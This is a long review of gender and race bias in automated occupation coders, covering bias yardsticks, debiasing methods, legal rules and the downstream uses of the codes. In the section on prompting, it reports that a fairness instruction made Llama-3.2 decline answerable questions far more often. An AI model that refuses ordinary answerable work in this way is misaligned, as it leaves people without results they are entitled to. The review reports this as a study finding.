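American figures describe only one country, so *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) uses separate evidence for the United States, Nigeria, Kenya and India. The choice of country may matter less for strongly gendered jobs. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) used American and global figures, and its stereotypically male and female jobs differed clearly from an even split in both. But the researchers had four language models find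 the figures, which is risky when the figures are a baseline for testing models.

The figures also describe only one year. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) acknowledges that its labour statistics are from 2023, but the texts it compares with them were written over decades. Women's share of American executives and managers rose by 12 percentage points between 1970 and 1980, even with the list of categories held fixed, so the same output could have looked fair by the 1970 figure and biased by the 1980 one.

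The categories are also hard to match. *Working with AI* (2025) explains that the American survey tables that give sex and race use a different taxonomy from the SOC and O\*NET-SOC. These tables often combine several SOC codes into one, so mistaking one of those codes for another would not show up in the comparison. Some job titles have no obvious match. For "laborer", *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) had to substitute every job with substantial manual labour. Researchers can also misread the statistics. Gorti and colleagues write that women make up only 19.8% of the American workforce, when the true figure is nearly half.

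The most serious objection to using the real workforce as the yardstick is that it is unequal. Kotek and colleagues argue that women are rare in some professions because of historical barriers, and that a model that accurately reflects this helps amplify the bias. The argument is convincing for software that suggests careers to teenagers, but much less so for an occupation coder. A coder is meant to record the work people already do, so if few of a country's surgeons are women, the country's statistics should show that.

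### Which question each yardstick answers

The dispute arises partly because people are addressing different questions. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) separates descriptive tests, which cover what is true, from normative tests, which cover what should happen, and generally advises against averaging scores from different tests. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) extends this by measuring how a model's answers change when the same scenario is presented in both descriptive and normative forms.

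| Yardstick | Question it answers | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | Is the coder as likely to recognise a woman's job as a man's? | Coding real people |
| Matching the workforce | Does the output have the same gender mix as the occupation? | Employment totals |
| Equal representation | Do women and men appear equally often? | Invented characters and pictures |

The same output can look much more biased by one yardstick than by another. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one image generator showed women in 31% of its pictures of hair stylists. That is 61 percentage points below women's share of hair stylists in the American workforce, but only 19 points below an even split.

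An occupation coder can match the workforce's gender split and still misclassify people, so matching that split isn't a sufficient yardstick. Suppose a city has 600 female and 1,400 male managers, so women are 30% of managers. A coder could recognise all the men, miss 120 of the women and wrongly classify 120 female assistants as managers. Its totals for men and women would be correct, but it would have given 240 women the wrong code. Equal representation would be a worse yardstick, because the coder could achieve it only by leaving out 800 male managers, wrongly classifying 800 other women as managers, or doing some of both.

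The city's figures are a useful check on the totals, but figures from elsewhere can mislead. If women were 45% of managers in the United States, a coder that classified everyone in the city correctly would seem to have missed a third of the women. A developer who adjusted it to match the American figure would introduce errors.

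## Reducing unequal errors and what each method costs

When an audit finds that a coder misclassifies more women than men, the developer has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. Retraining the model won't help a subsistence farmer whose work has no suitable code. Nor will adding job titles stop the model from labelling a surgeon as a physician because of her name. Some remedies also narrow a gap by lowering accuracy for the group that used to have fewer errors, so tests should report each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

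### Changing what the taxonomy can record

The easiest change is to add local job titles to the entries that the software searches. A Kenyan developer could list "boda boda rider" (a motorcycle taxi driver) under taxi drivers. This would help the software find the right code, but the American task ratings attached to that code may still not fit the job.

A coder can also assign several codes to one person. Someone who looks after children four days a week and keeps the nursery's accounts on the fifth would count as 0.8 of a childcare worker and 0.2 of a bookkeeper. This makes the results harder to compare with official tables that count only a main job. A "no good match" option keeps subsistence farmers out of the management group, but somebody has to read and sort those records, or they become another "all other" row like the ones Oliver criticised.

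Keeping the original text lets the developer recode everything when a new edition or a better model is released. It also puts privacy at risk, because a rare job and an employer's name can together identify a person. There seem to be no published tests of how much any of these changes narrows the gaps between groups.

### Removing gender from the input

Deleting names and pronouns is a simple method, but it works surprisingly well. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) trained a simple classifier on the *Bias in Bios* biographies with and without first names and pronouns. Like Lin and colleagues, they measured the overall gender gap as the root mean square of the occupations' gaps in true positive rate. Removing these words cut the overall gap from 17.3 to 11.1 percentage points and the largest gap in any occupation from 51.1 to 38.5 points. The average true positive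 rate across occupations fell only from 78.8% to 78.5%.

About two thirds of the gender gap remained after scrubbing, because the text still contains other clues to gender. Scrubbing also barely reduced the racial gap, from 5.1 to 4.9 points. The developer should keep the deleted details in a separate file, because a later audit will need them to compare groups.

For gendered job titles, the developer can convert both forms to one before coding, or average their embeddings. Let **a** and **b** be the embeddings of *Autor* and *Autorin*, scaled to length 1. The coder replaces both with the same vector:

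**m** = (**a** + **b**) / 2

Both titles now produce the same list of suggestions, because the coder receives the same input for each. For any taxonomy entry **c**, **m** · **c** is the average of **a** · **c** and **b** · **c**, so the new ranking follows the average of the two old similarity scores. That average can favour the wrong occupation, as in this invented example:

| Input | Similarity to the correct occupation | Similarity to a wrong one | Coder's choice |
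|---|---|---|---|
| *Autor* | 0.70 | 0.68 | Correct |
| *Autorin* | 0.60 | 0.66 | Wrong |
| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.67 | Wrong for both |

Averaging has removed the difference between the two titles, but only because the coder now gets both wrong. In the study of 39 German pairs, the correct code was often missing from the first five suggestions, so even if both titles in a pair produced the same list, that list would often lack the correct code. Kononykhina and colleagues suggest training the embedding model to place the two forms close together, but they did not test this.

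Either approach needs a reliable list of pairs. *Krankenschwester* (nurse) doesn't fit the usual pattern of endings, and some apparent pairs differ in meaning. A *Sekretärin* usually works in an office, while a *Sekretär* may be a trade union official.

### Changing the training data

Reweighting gives some training examples more influence than others, so that gender no longer predicts the occupation. Each example's weight is the number of people its gender group would have in the occupation if gender and occupation were unrelated, divided by the number it actually has.

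If only the paralegals and attorneys in the *Bias in Bios* training data were reweighted, each of the 173 male paralegals would get a weight of 3.9 and each of the 973 female paralegals a weight of 0.48. The weighted data would then have 5.4 paralegals per 100 attorneys among both women and men. For the biography whose wording was ten times as likely for a paralegal as for an attorney, the probability of "paralegal" would be 35% for both sexes, instead of 55% for a woman and 12% for a man.

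The model treats women and men with that biography alike, but it now classifies them all as attorneys. Female paralegals whom it used to classify correctly now get the wrong code, and male paralegals still do. The 173 men, including any with unusual or mislabelled biographies, also have a large influence on the model.

Another method is to add counterfactual data. The developer copies each biography, swaps the names, pronouns and gendered endings, and keeps the same occupation label. The training data then contains "she" and "he" equally often in every occupation. This doubles the training text, and it doesn't balance clues that the swap misses, such as membership of a women's professional association.

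Adversarial training uses a second model, trained to predict gender from the first model's internal representation of the text. The first model learns to classify occupations while making those predictions fail. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) describe such systems as notoriously hard to train. They cite earlier work in which a new classifier could often still recover the information after the adversary had failed to find it.

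Lin and colleagues mention all three approaches but report no results for them on biographies. They did test Auto-Debias, which searches for prompts that expose a model's bias and then trains the model to respond to them more evenly. It left the gender gap almost unchanged in Llama-3.1 and widened it from 25.6 to 27.3 points in Llama-3.2.

All these methods take the reference labels as correct, so they can't remove a bias that the labels contain.

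### Removing gender directions from embeddings

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a more direct method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts by training a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings. The classifier's weights form a vector **w**, which points in the direction that best separates women from men. INLP then removes the part of each embedding **x** that lies along it:

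**x**′ = **x** − ((**w** · **x**) / (**w** · **w**)) **w**

Now **w** · **x**′ = 0 for every text, so that classifier can no longer predict gender. Another linear classifier may still predict it from a different direction, so the procedure repeats until none does better than guessing. For the biographies, the researchers trained each new classifier on people in one randomly chosen occupation, to remove gender differences within jobs as well as between them. They then retrained the occupation classifier on the altered embeddings.

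| Representation of the text | Classifiers used to remove gender | Accuracy before and after | Gender gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 points |
| Summed word embeddings | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 points |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 points |

With BERT, INLP roughly halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, or about 5,600 more people assigned the wrong occupation in a test set of 98,344. INLP made the bag-of-words classifier more accurate, but it reduced the gap by about the same proportion as scrubbing alone did for Romanov and colleagues' similar classifier.

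INLP removes only what a linear classifier can detect. In a separate test on word embeddings, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at labelling words as male or female from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85.0% right. A coder with further neural layers after the projection could therefore still use gender.

Later methods address some of these weaknesses. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection removes linear gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier with a neural network, so it can also remove nonlinear gender information.

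### Penalising a link with names

INLP requires a gender label for everyone in the training data. Romanov and colleagues wanted a method that didn't, partly because anti-discrimination law limits the use of such information in employment, even for reducing bias. They instead used embeddings of names, which already reflect gender, race and age.

Their method adds a penalty to the usual measure of error, *L*, that the classifier minimises in training:

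*L*total = *L* + *λL*names

The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, the penalty is based on a covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For each occupation *c*:

**v***c* = average of (*p* − *p̄*)(**n** − **n̄**) over the people in *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to a person's true occupation, and **n** is the average of the embeddings of their first and last names. The bars mark averages within the occupation. *L*names is the average length of the vectors **v***c*. If surgeons called Mary tend to get a lower *p* than surgeons called John, the vector for surgeons gets longer and the penalty rises. The other version groups similar names into clusters and penalises differences in average *p* between them. The classifier never receives the names as input, so it doesn't need them once it is trained.

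| Training method | Average true positive rate | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8% | 17.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Covariance penalty, *λ* = 1 | 78.5% | 16.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Cluster penalty, *λ* = 2 | 78.1% | 16.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Names and pronouns deleted, no penalty | 78.5% | 11.1 points | 4.9 points |
| Names and pronouns deleted, cluster penalty, *λ* = 1 | 78.2% | 10.7 points | 4.8 points |

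The penalty barely reduced the gender gap, and deleting names and pronouns reduced it far more. One reason the penalty did so little is that the classifier overfit, learning details of its training data that didn't carry over to new people. With the stronger cluster penalty, the gap was only 5 points on the training biographies. The race results are especially uncertain because the researchers inferred race from names.

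The method did better at predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, where it reduced the gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points and lowered accuracy by half a point. But that task had two possible answers instead of 28. The data also had no names, so the researchers generated them from each person's recorded race and gender, which made the names unusually good clues to both.

### Editing a language model's neurons

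The largest recent reduction in unequal errors on biographies comes from changing a language model's internal values without retraining it. Lin and colleagues gave the model sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. They calculated how much each value entering the model's final layer contributed to the difference in its answers, then set the most influential values to a constant. In a second version, they looked for the values that make the model guess a person's group from a stereotyped word.

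The table gives their results for Llama-3.2, along with three prompts they tried for comparison:

| Method | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Gap within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.8% | 68.7% | 25.6 points |
| Editing values that respond to a stated group | 79.4% | 70.0% | 10.5 points |
| Editing values that guess the group | 78.5% | 76.2% | 14.9 points |
| Asking the model to be fair | 74.1% | 67.4% | 30.9 points |
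| Asking it to explain invalid assumptions first | 74.0% | 67.9% | 30.2 points |
| A prompt based on a causal model of bias | 56.1% | 53.9% | 29.1 points |

Both kinds of editing made the model more accurate for women and for men. The version with the smallest gap within occupations widened the overall accuracy gap, which also depends on the jobs people have, from 6.2 to 9.4 points in women's favour. A developer who wants similar overall accuracy for women and men may prefer the other version.

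Heavy editing damages the model. On a separate test of sentence completion, one of the harshest settings reduced the share of meaningful answers about gender from nearly 100% to 67%. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out commercial models available only through a web service.

Choosing a different model may be easier than repairing one, but a small gap between the jobs predicted for women and men is not enough reason to choose a model. In tests by Kher and colleagues, SmolLM2-1.7B had a smaller gap than Qwen2.5-0.5B (13.3% versus 28.3%) but classified fewer biographies correctly (28.7% versus 47.1%). A model that predicted the same job for everyone would have a gap of zero.

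### Changing the prompt

Asking a model to be fair is the easiest remedy to try, but the Llama-3.2 results suggest that it is unreliable. In Llama-3.1, a similar instruction barely changed the gap, which was 28.5 points without it and 28.9 with it.

Such instructions can also make a model decline to answer too often. Lin and colleagues tested this with BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, some of which lack the information needed for an answer and should be answered "unknown". The instruction raised Llama-3.2's accuracy on these questions from 59.0% to 82.8% but lowered its accuracy on the answerable ones from 84.6% to 69.0%. An occupation coder with the same problem would leave clear job descriptions uncoded.

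Supplying the model with definitions from the taxonomy has better support. Achananuparp and colleagues compared two kinds of solved example in their three-stage coder, one that explained the answer with O\*NET's definition and one that used reasoning written by a language model. The definition raised precision from 76.9% to 81.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by 7 to 12 points with four other models. The researchers also reported a cost 72% lower than that of asking GPT-4o directly.

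Without reported results by group, the effect on bias is unknown. A definition might help by giving the model information beyond a name. It could also strengthen the coder's tendency to assume typical duties.

Gorti and colleagues used US labour statistics to help choose examples for the prompt. The examples gave stereotyped sentences to avoid, such as "The Indian man works as a software engineer", and alternatives, such as "My neighbor works as a teacher". The model then had to choose a job for someone described only by ethnicity, religion and gender, and the ideal answer was "cannot determine". They report that 32 examples reduced bias by 65% on average.

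Their measure of success makes that figure hard to interpret:

Bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2*b*/*m* − 1)

Here *b* is the number of biased answers and *m* is the number of "cannot determine" answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are "cannot determine", 20 are stereotyped and 40 name some other job. Its accuracy is 40%, and its score is 0.6 × (40/40 − 1) = 0, which looks like no bias. BBQ's original measure can't exceed 1 because it divides by the number of answers other than "unknown", but this version gave Llama 3.1 a starting score of 1.28. That score fell to 0.05 with 32 examples, although the researchers write elsewhere that the examples did not debias Llama 3.1's answers.

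Gorti and colleagues count closeness to American workforce shares as a sign of low bias, but those shares are a disputed target even in the United States. A model could hardly learn the shares from the method itself, because the example sentences they print contain no percentages. However, a developer who adjusted the examples until the output matched the American figures would be building those figures into the coder.

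The larger problem is that occupation coding is a different task. "Cannot determine" is a sensible reply to a question about an unknown Christian woman, but not to a description of a woman's actual job.

### Leaving uncertain cases uncoded

A coder can abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. This usually raises accuracy among the remaining records, though it does not catch confident mistakes. Abstention may also affect groups unequally. Suppose a coder assigns codes to 800 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women, because more of the women gave vague job titles. Even if 95% of the assigned codes are correct in each group, women make up 50% of all the workers but only 43% of those coded. The developer should therefore report the abstention rate for each group and keep the uncoded people in the totals.

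The coder can offer a list of likely occupations instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction uses biographies with known occupations to set the length of the list. For each biography, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true occupation, then finds the cutoff that 90% of these scores fall below. For a new person, the list includes every occupation whose score is under the cutoff, and it should contain the right one about 90% of the time, a share called coverage.

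Separate cutoffs for women and men give both groups 90% coverage overall, but can leave large gaps between them within individual occupations. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of up to 16.1 points in a test on the biographies. The researchers then adjusted the scores in each occupation, making the occupation easier to list for the gender with lower coverage and harder to list for the other, and recalculated the two cutoffs. The largest gap fell to 9.0 points, and the average list grew by 0.012 occupations, or about one extra suggestion for every 80 people.

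There is a limit to what such adjustments can do. If women's overall coverage stays at 90%, a gain for female surgeons has to come from women in other occupations. Let *ε* be the largest loss of coverage that the developer will accept in any occupation. Let *s* be the share of women who are in the occupation that needs help, and *A* the share in occupations where women have higher coverage than men. Then:

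Largest possible reduction in the gap = *ε*(1 + *A*/*s*)

If *ε* is 1 point and *A* is 30%, an occupation with 1% of the women could gain up to 31 points, enough to close most gaps, while one with 30% of the women could gain at most 2.

Group-specific adjustments require each person's gender, which the coder may have to infer from a name. They also leave out people who are neither women nor men. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. Whether that ban would cover an occupation coder probably depends on whether an employer uses its codes to select people or a statistics agency uses them only for counting.

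### Sending uncertain cases to people

Human reviewers can use information the software lacks, such as what a particular employer does, but their time is expensive. If the software sent 20,000 of 100,000 records for review, one person working at the speed Langezaal and colleagues give would need more than seven months.

Review can also bring back the bias it is meant to catch. A reviewer who sees a woman's name beside "locomotive driver" may change the code for the same reason census clerks did. Reviewers should therefore code without seeing names, pronouns or the program's suggestion, as in an audit. They should also check a random sample of the records that the program coded with high confidence.

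Giving reviewers a list of suggestions can improve accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in randomised trials of three tasks, in which people chose an answer with or without a model's list. The difference was larger when the lists were designed to give every group equal coverage.

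This is probably because groups that are harder to classify need longer lists to reach the same coverage, and people benefit less from long lists. Cresswell and colleagues recommend lists of similar length for each group instead, but that may be hard to achieve within occupations. When Gao and colleagues aimed their adjustment at list length, the largest gap on the biographies fell only from 0.065 to 0.063 occupations. The trial participants were paid volunteers, so trained occupation coders might respond differently.

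### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of the errors | Remedy to try | Evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suitable code for the job | Local titles, several codes, a "no good match" option | No test by group | Results are harder to compare with official tables |
| Biased reference labels | New labels from people who can't see names or gender | No direct test of the effect on a coder | Takes time, and the text may still reveal gender |
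| Names and pronouns | Delete them from training data and new records | Gender gap fell from 17.3 to 11.1 points | Other words still reveal gender |
| Masculine and feminine job titles | Convert both to one form or average their embeddings | Identical suggestions guaranteed | Both may be wrong |
| Other gendered wording | INLP | Gap in BERT fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points | Accuracy fell by 5.7 points |
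| Associations inside a language model | Edit the values that cause them | Gap in Llama-3.2 fell from 25.6 to 10.5 points | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Poor knowledge of the taxonomy | Definitions in the prompt | Precision rose from 76.9% to 81.1% | Effect on group gaps unknown |
| Vague job descriptions | Abstention, then review without names | No test in occupation coding | Expensive, and may leave more of one group uncoded |

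## Deciding what the codes may be used for

A wrong code reinforces a stereotype only if it affects a statistic, a decision or somebody's beliefs, and the effect lasts longest if it carries over into later data. Some of these steps have much better evidence than others:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A classifier makes more errors for women or for men in the same occupation | Shown for biographies, not measured for O\*NET-SOC coders |
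| Unequal errors distort statistics about the groups | Follows from arithmetic, but the size in real studies is unknown |
| Wrong codes change who gets an interview or sees a vacancy | Argued |
| Skewed search results change what people believe about an occupation | Shown for pictures, not for codes |
| Model output returns as labels or training data | Shown |
| Reusing that output makes a coder more biased | Shown for a small model trained on biographies, argued for coders in use |

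### Statistics about groups

Career229K, the dataset behind *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis*, covers the first five years of 228,710 American graduates' careers. The researchers counted people as upwardly mobile if the wage attached to their job was higher in the fifth year than in the first, which was true of 53.7%. They estimated how gender, race and job changes were related to the odds of moving up, controlling for factors including education, starting wage and industry.

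Women's odds of moving up were 14% lower than men's. Black graduates' odds were 7% lower than White graduates', Asian graduates' were 14% higher, and Hispanic graduates' did not differ significantly. Changing occupation within the same firm had the strongest link with moving up, multiplying the odds by about 2.7 for men and 2.5 for women. According to the abstract, Black graduates also gained less than White graduates from changing jobs, but the main regressions show no significant difference in those gains.

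These wages are state averages for each SOC code and year, not the graduates' own pay, so the code largely determines whether someone seems to have moved up. In crowdsourced ratings, the study's coder had a precision of 72%, against 65% for the codes supplied with the data. The study reports no breakdown by gender or race. The coder used only a job title and an employer, so names and pronouns could not affect its output, but it could still make more mistakes for women if their job titles were vaguer or their occupations harder to code.

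The manager audit shows what unequal errors could do to a study like this. Suppose all 1,000 women and 1,000 men are managers who earn \$100,000. A researcher who doesn't know their pay uses the typical wage for each assigned code: \$100,000 for managers, \$50,000 for administrative assistants and \$75,000 for other jobs. The averages are:

Women: (800 × \$100,000 + 150 × \$50,000 + 50 × \$75,000) / 1,000 = \$91,250

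Men: (880 × \$100,000 + 60 × \$50,000 + 60 × \$75,000) / 1,000 = \$95,500

The researcher would find a pay gap of \$4,250 between people with identical pay. The method can also hide a real gap. If the coder made no mistakes but the women earned only \$90,000, both averages would be \$100,000.

Measures of mobility have the same weakness. If these managers all started as assistants and the coder got everyone's first job right, the data would show a move up for only 94% of the men and 85% of the women, because the coder still classifies the rest as assistants. For someone with an even chance of moving up, the 14% difference in odds in Career229K is a gap of only about 4 percentage points. Much smaller differences in coding errors than those in the example could create a gap of that size or conceal part of a larger one. Researchers can tell which only by checking the codes separately for women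 and men.

The race results also depend on a program that inferred race from names. In tests, it correctly identified 93% of White people and 82% of Hispanic people, but only 47% of Black people and 40% of Asian people. The researchers expect these errors to shrink the measured differences, but they cite evidence that errors in name-based methods are related to people's social and economic background, so the estimates could be too large or too small.

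### Candidate search and job recommendations

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a statistic, but that doesn't help a person with the wrong code. On a recruitment site that finds candidates by code alone, an employer looking for managers would miss 200 of the 1,000 women and 120 of the 1,000 men. None of them would get a rejection, so they would have no reason to suspect a mistake. If the site also used codes to recommend vacancies, 150 of the women would see advertisements for assistants, and any who took such a job would then match the code they had wrongly been given.

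This chain of events is plausible, but no study cited here has followed candidates through a site that works this way. The harm would also depend on the site's design. A site that searches the full text of résumés, or each person's five most likely codes, would miss fewer people.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in hiring whether or not the employer uses software. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of tools whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring. An occupation code could count as such a classification if employers rely on it to choose candidates.

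### The EU's rules for hiring software

The EU AI Act bans some AI uses and puts its strictest remaining duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Suppliers' duties will include managing risks, checking their data, keeping records and allowing human oversight.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model if the supplier sold one before the deadline. For systems used by public authorities, such as a state employment agency, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026).

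Whether an occupation coder is high-risk will depend on how people use its codes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which are not legally binding, describe several similar systems:

| System | Position in the draft |
|---|---|
| An employment agency's program that uses occupational classifications and CVs to match candidates with vacancies | High-risk |
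| A tool that jobseekers use themselves to rank vacancies | Not in the high-risk category |
| Software that only organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search | In the category but exempt |
| Software that sorts degrees into standard categories without judging them | Probably exempt, as a preparatory task |

The draft exempts software for organising CVs on the grounds that it has no material impact on recruitment. By analogy, a program that only adds occupation codes to CVs might be exempt. That would be a mistake if recruiters then searched by code, because a manager wrongly coded as an assistant would not appear in a search for managers. A supplier could test whether its program has a material impact by counting the suitable women and men whom searches miss because of a wrong code.

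Under the draft, the exemption also does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate someone's personal characteristics, and adding a human reviewer does not by itself make a system exempt. It is less clear whether assigning an occupation code counts as profiling, since the code is supposed to describe a job rather than evaluate the person doing it.

The 2026 regulation also makes audits by race easier. EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, and an earlier exception for checking bias covered only suppliers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI systems. They may use such data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it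 once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the permitted storage period ends. Sex is not classed as sensitive data, so an audit by gender does not need the exception.

### Visas and discrimination cases

American employers who want to hire someone on an H-1B visa, which is for skilled foreign workers, must give the job an SOC code. They have to pay at least the "prevailing wage" for that occupation and area, or what they pay similar staff if that is higher. The government sets four prevailing wages for each occupation, according to experience and responsibility. Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026) reports that a proposed rule to raise all four was in its final federal review in November.

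The code also mattered in the 2026 H-1B lottery, which gave applicants more entries if their offered pay reached a higher wage level for their occupation. A code for a lower-paid occupation could therefore reduce the minimum the employer had to pay and improve the applicant's chance of a visa.

Employers propose these codes and the Department of Labor can challenge them, so an automated coder's bias would matter only if an employer or the department relied on its suggestions. An employer may have a financial reason to prefer a particular code, so agreement between the employer and the automated coder is not enough to show that the code is right.

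SOC codes can be used in discrimination cases to estimate who was available for a job. According to JD Supra (2024), a legal news site, most federal contractors used SOC-based census tables for these estimates in their affirmative action plans. The Department of Labor's contract compliance office often used SOC-based wage statistics to calculate back pay.

Contractors had to write those plans under Executive Order 11246, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In another order that April, he told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and courts can still compare an employer's staff with the qualified workforce.

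A biased coder could affect that comparison. Suppose women are half of an area's qualified managers but only 920 of the 2,000 managers at a large firm. If the firm hired without regard to sex, the expected number would be 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 22. The firm is 3.6 standard deviations short, and the US Supreme Court has treated a gap of more than two or three as suspicious. But if the benchmark came from a coder whose errors put women at 46.1% of managers, as in the manager audit, the expected number would be 922 and the firm would appear to be only two women short.

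Changes to the SOC itself, such as moving 911 telecommunicators to another group, would also affect these benchmarks, but only after agencies start publishing data under the 2028 edition.

### What people believe about an occupation

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) reports a test of whether skewed pictures of an occupation change people's beliefs about who does it. Participants estimated the share of women in various occupations and later saw image search results with an altered mix of women and men. When they estimated again, their answers moved towards the mix in the pictures by about 7% on average.

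Pictures can also influence choices. In *Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) used pictures of workers in unfamiliar occupations in experiments with 395 people. The gender mix in the pictures affected whom participants imagined as typical of the occupation and whom they would hire.

Occupation codes are text, which may strengthen gender associations less than pictures do. In *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had people search Google for either pictures or written descriptions of occupations. Those who searched for pictures afterwards associated the occupations more strongly with one gender than those who searched for descriptions did.

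No experiment cited here used the output of an occupation coder. Most people never see the codes, so any effect on their beliefs would probably come from charts or search results based on them. Seeing one of these may have only a tiny effect. In the manager audit, women were 47.6% of the correctly coded managers instead of 50%, a difference a viewer would hardly notice. Larger distortions or years of exposure might matter more, but nobody seems to have tested either with occupation codes.

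### Output that returns as data

Language models already supply some of the labels used to test occupation coders. In October 2025 the career study scored four models against labels that GPT-4o had picked to test the three-stage coder. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 72%, GPT-4.1 Mini 61% and Llama 3.1 8B 47%. A newer model would be marked wrong if it found a better code than the earlier systems had.

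Model output is also used for training. Achananuparp and colleagues cite two projects from 2023 that used language models to generate training data for classifiers of job skills.

It is less certain that training occupation coders on their own labels makes them more biased. When Proskurina and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it had generated, its gender gap grew for several rounds. A working coder might avoid this if people corrected its labels between rounds, but not if they tended to accept whatever it suggested. The EU regulation mentions this risk where it allows the use of sensitive data to check for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

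If developers have recorded which codes a program assigned, they can leave those codes out of later training data. A human-labelled test set, kept out of training, would show whether the gap between groups is growing.

### What each use should require

The evidence a developer needs should depend on what happens to a person whose code is wrong:

| Use | Evidence to require | Seeing and correcting the code |
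|---|---|---|
| Statistics about groups | Error rates for each group in the same population, and results with and without correction | Respondents can confirm the code during the survey |
| Help with a human choice | Share of suitable people in each group whom the tool misses, and a test of how users respond to wrong codes | People can see and change their code before anyone searches |
| Automatic decisions about a person | Rates of harmful errors in each group, measured on the decision itself | People confirm the code first and can appeal to a human |

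Statistics can tolerate many wrong codes if researchers know how often each kind of error occurs. For one group and one occupation, the correction is:

True share = (measured share − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *t* is the true positive rate, and *f* is the share of people in other jobs whom the coder wrongly places in the occupation. Suppose 20% of women and 20% of men in a workforce are managers:

| | Women | Men |
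|---|---|---|
| *t* | 80% | 88% |
| *f* | 1% | 2% |
| Measured share of managers | 16.8% | 19.2% |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 18.5% | 21.5% |

Correcting with each group's own error rates removes the false gap of 2.4 percentage points. Applying the average rates to both groups instead widens the gap to 2.9 points, so a correction based on overall accuracy can be worse than no correction.

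To correct average wages, researchers can code a random sample by hand and calculate how much this changes the wage assigned to each person. They then add each group's average change to its average from the program's codes. In the wage example, this would add about \$8,750 for women and \$4,500 for men, bringing both averages to \$100,000. If the example's error rates held in a much larger population, hand-coding 400 women and 400 men would give the corrected gap a margin of error of about \$2,200, which is precise enough to show that the original gap of \$4,250 came largely from coding errors. Neither correction fixes the codes assigned to individuals.

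A tool that helps someone make a choice needs testing with the people who will use it. The Commission warns in its draft that agency staff may rely heavily on a matching system when they have many applications to process. A developer could give recruiters the same résumés with correct or incorrect codes and compare whom they shortlist. If the code changes their choices even though the résumé describes the job clearly, the site should display the person's own description more prominently or remove the code.

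Automatic decisions need stronger evidence than current coders provide. The three-stage O\*NET-SOC coder gave the wrong code to about one record in five, even though the test used common occupations. A code from such a program should not be enough to reject an applicant or set someone's pay. Automatic use is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, as when a survey program uses a provisional code to choose its next question.

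The applicant is often the best person to check the code. Asking applicants could also address the objection, which supporters of automation can raise, that human reviewers are slow and may share the same stereotypes. A site could show the suggested occupation in plain words, a few alternatives and the text it used, then ask which occupation fits best. Some people will choose a grander occupation than the one they have, just as some exaggerate on a résumé, so employers should still check claims that matter for the job.

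EU data protection law gives people the right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so in much of the country job seekers depend on what a site chooses to offer. After correcting a code, the site should update any copies it has sent to employers and mark the new code as confirmed by the person, so that a later run of the program doesn't overwrite it.

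The site should also count corrections by group. If women change "administrative assistant" to "manager" far more often than men do, the coder probably has a problem. Equal correction rates are weaker evidence that the coder works well, because people who never look at their code can't report errors in it.
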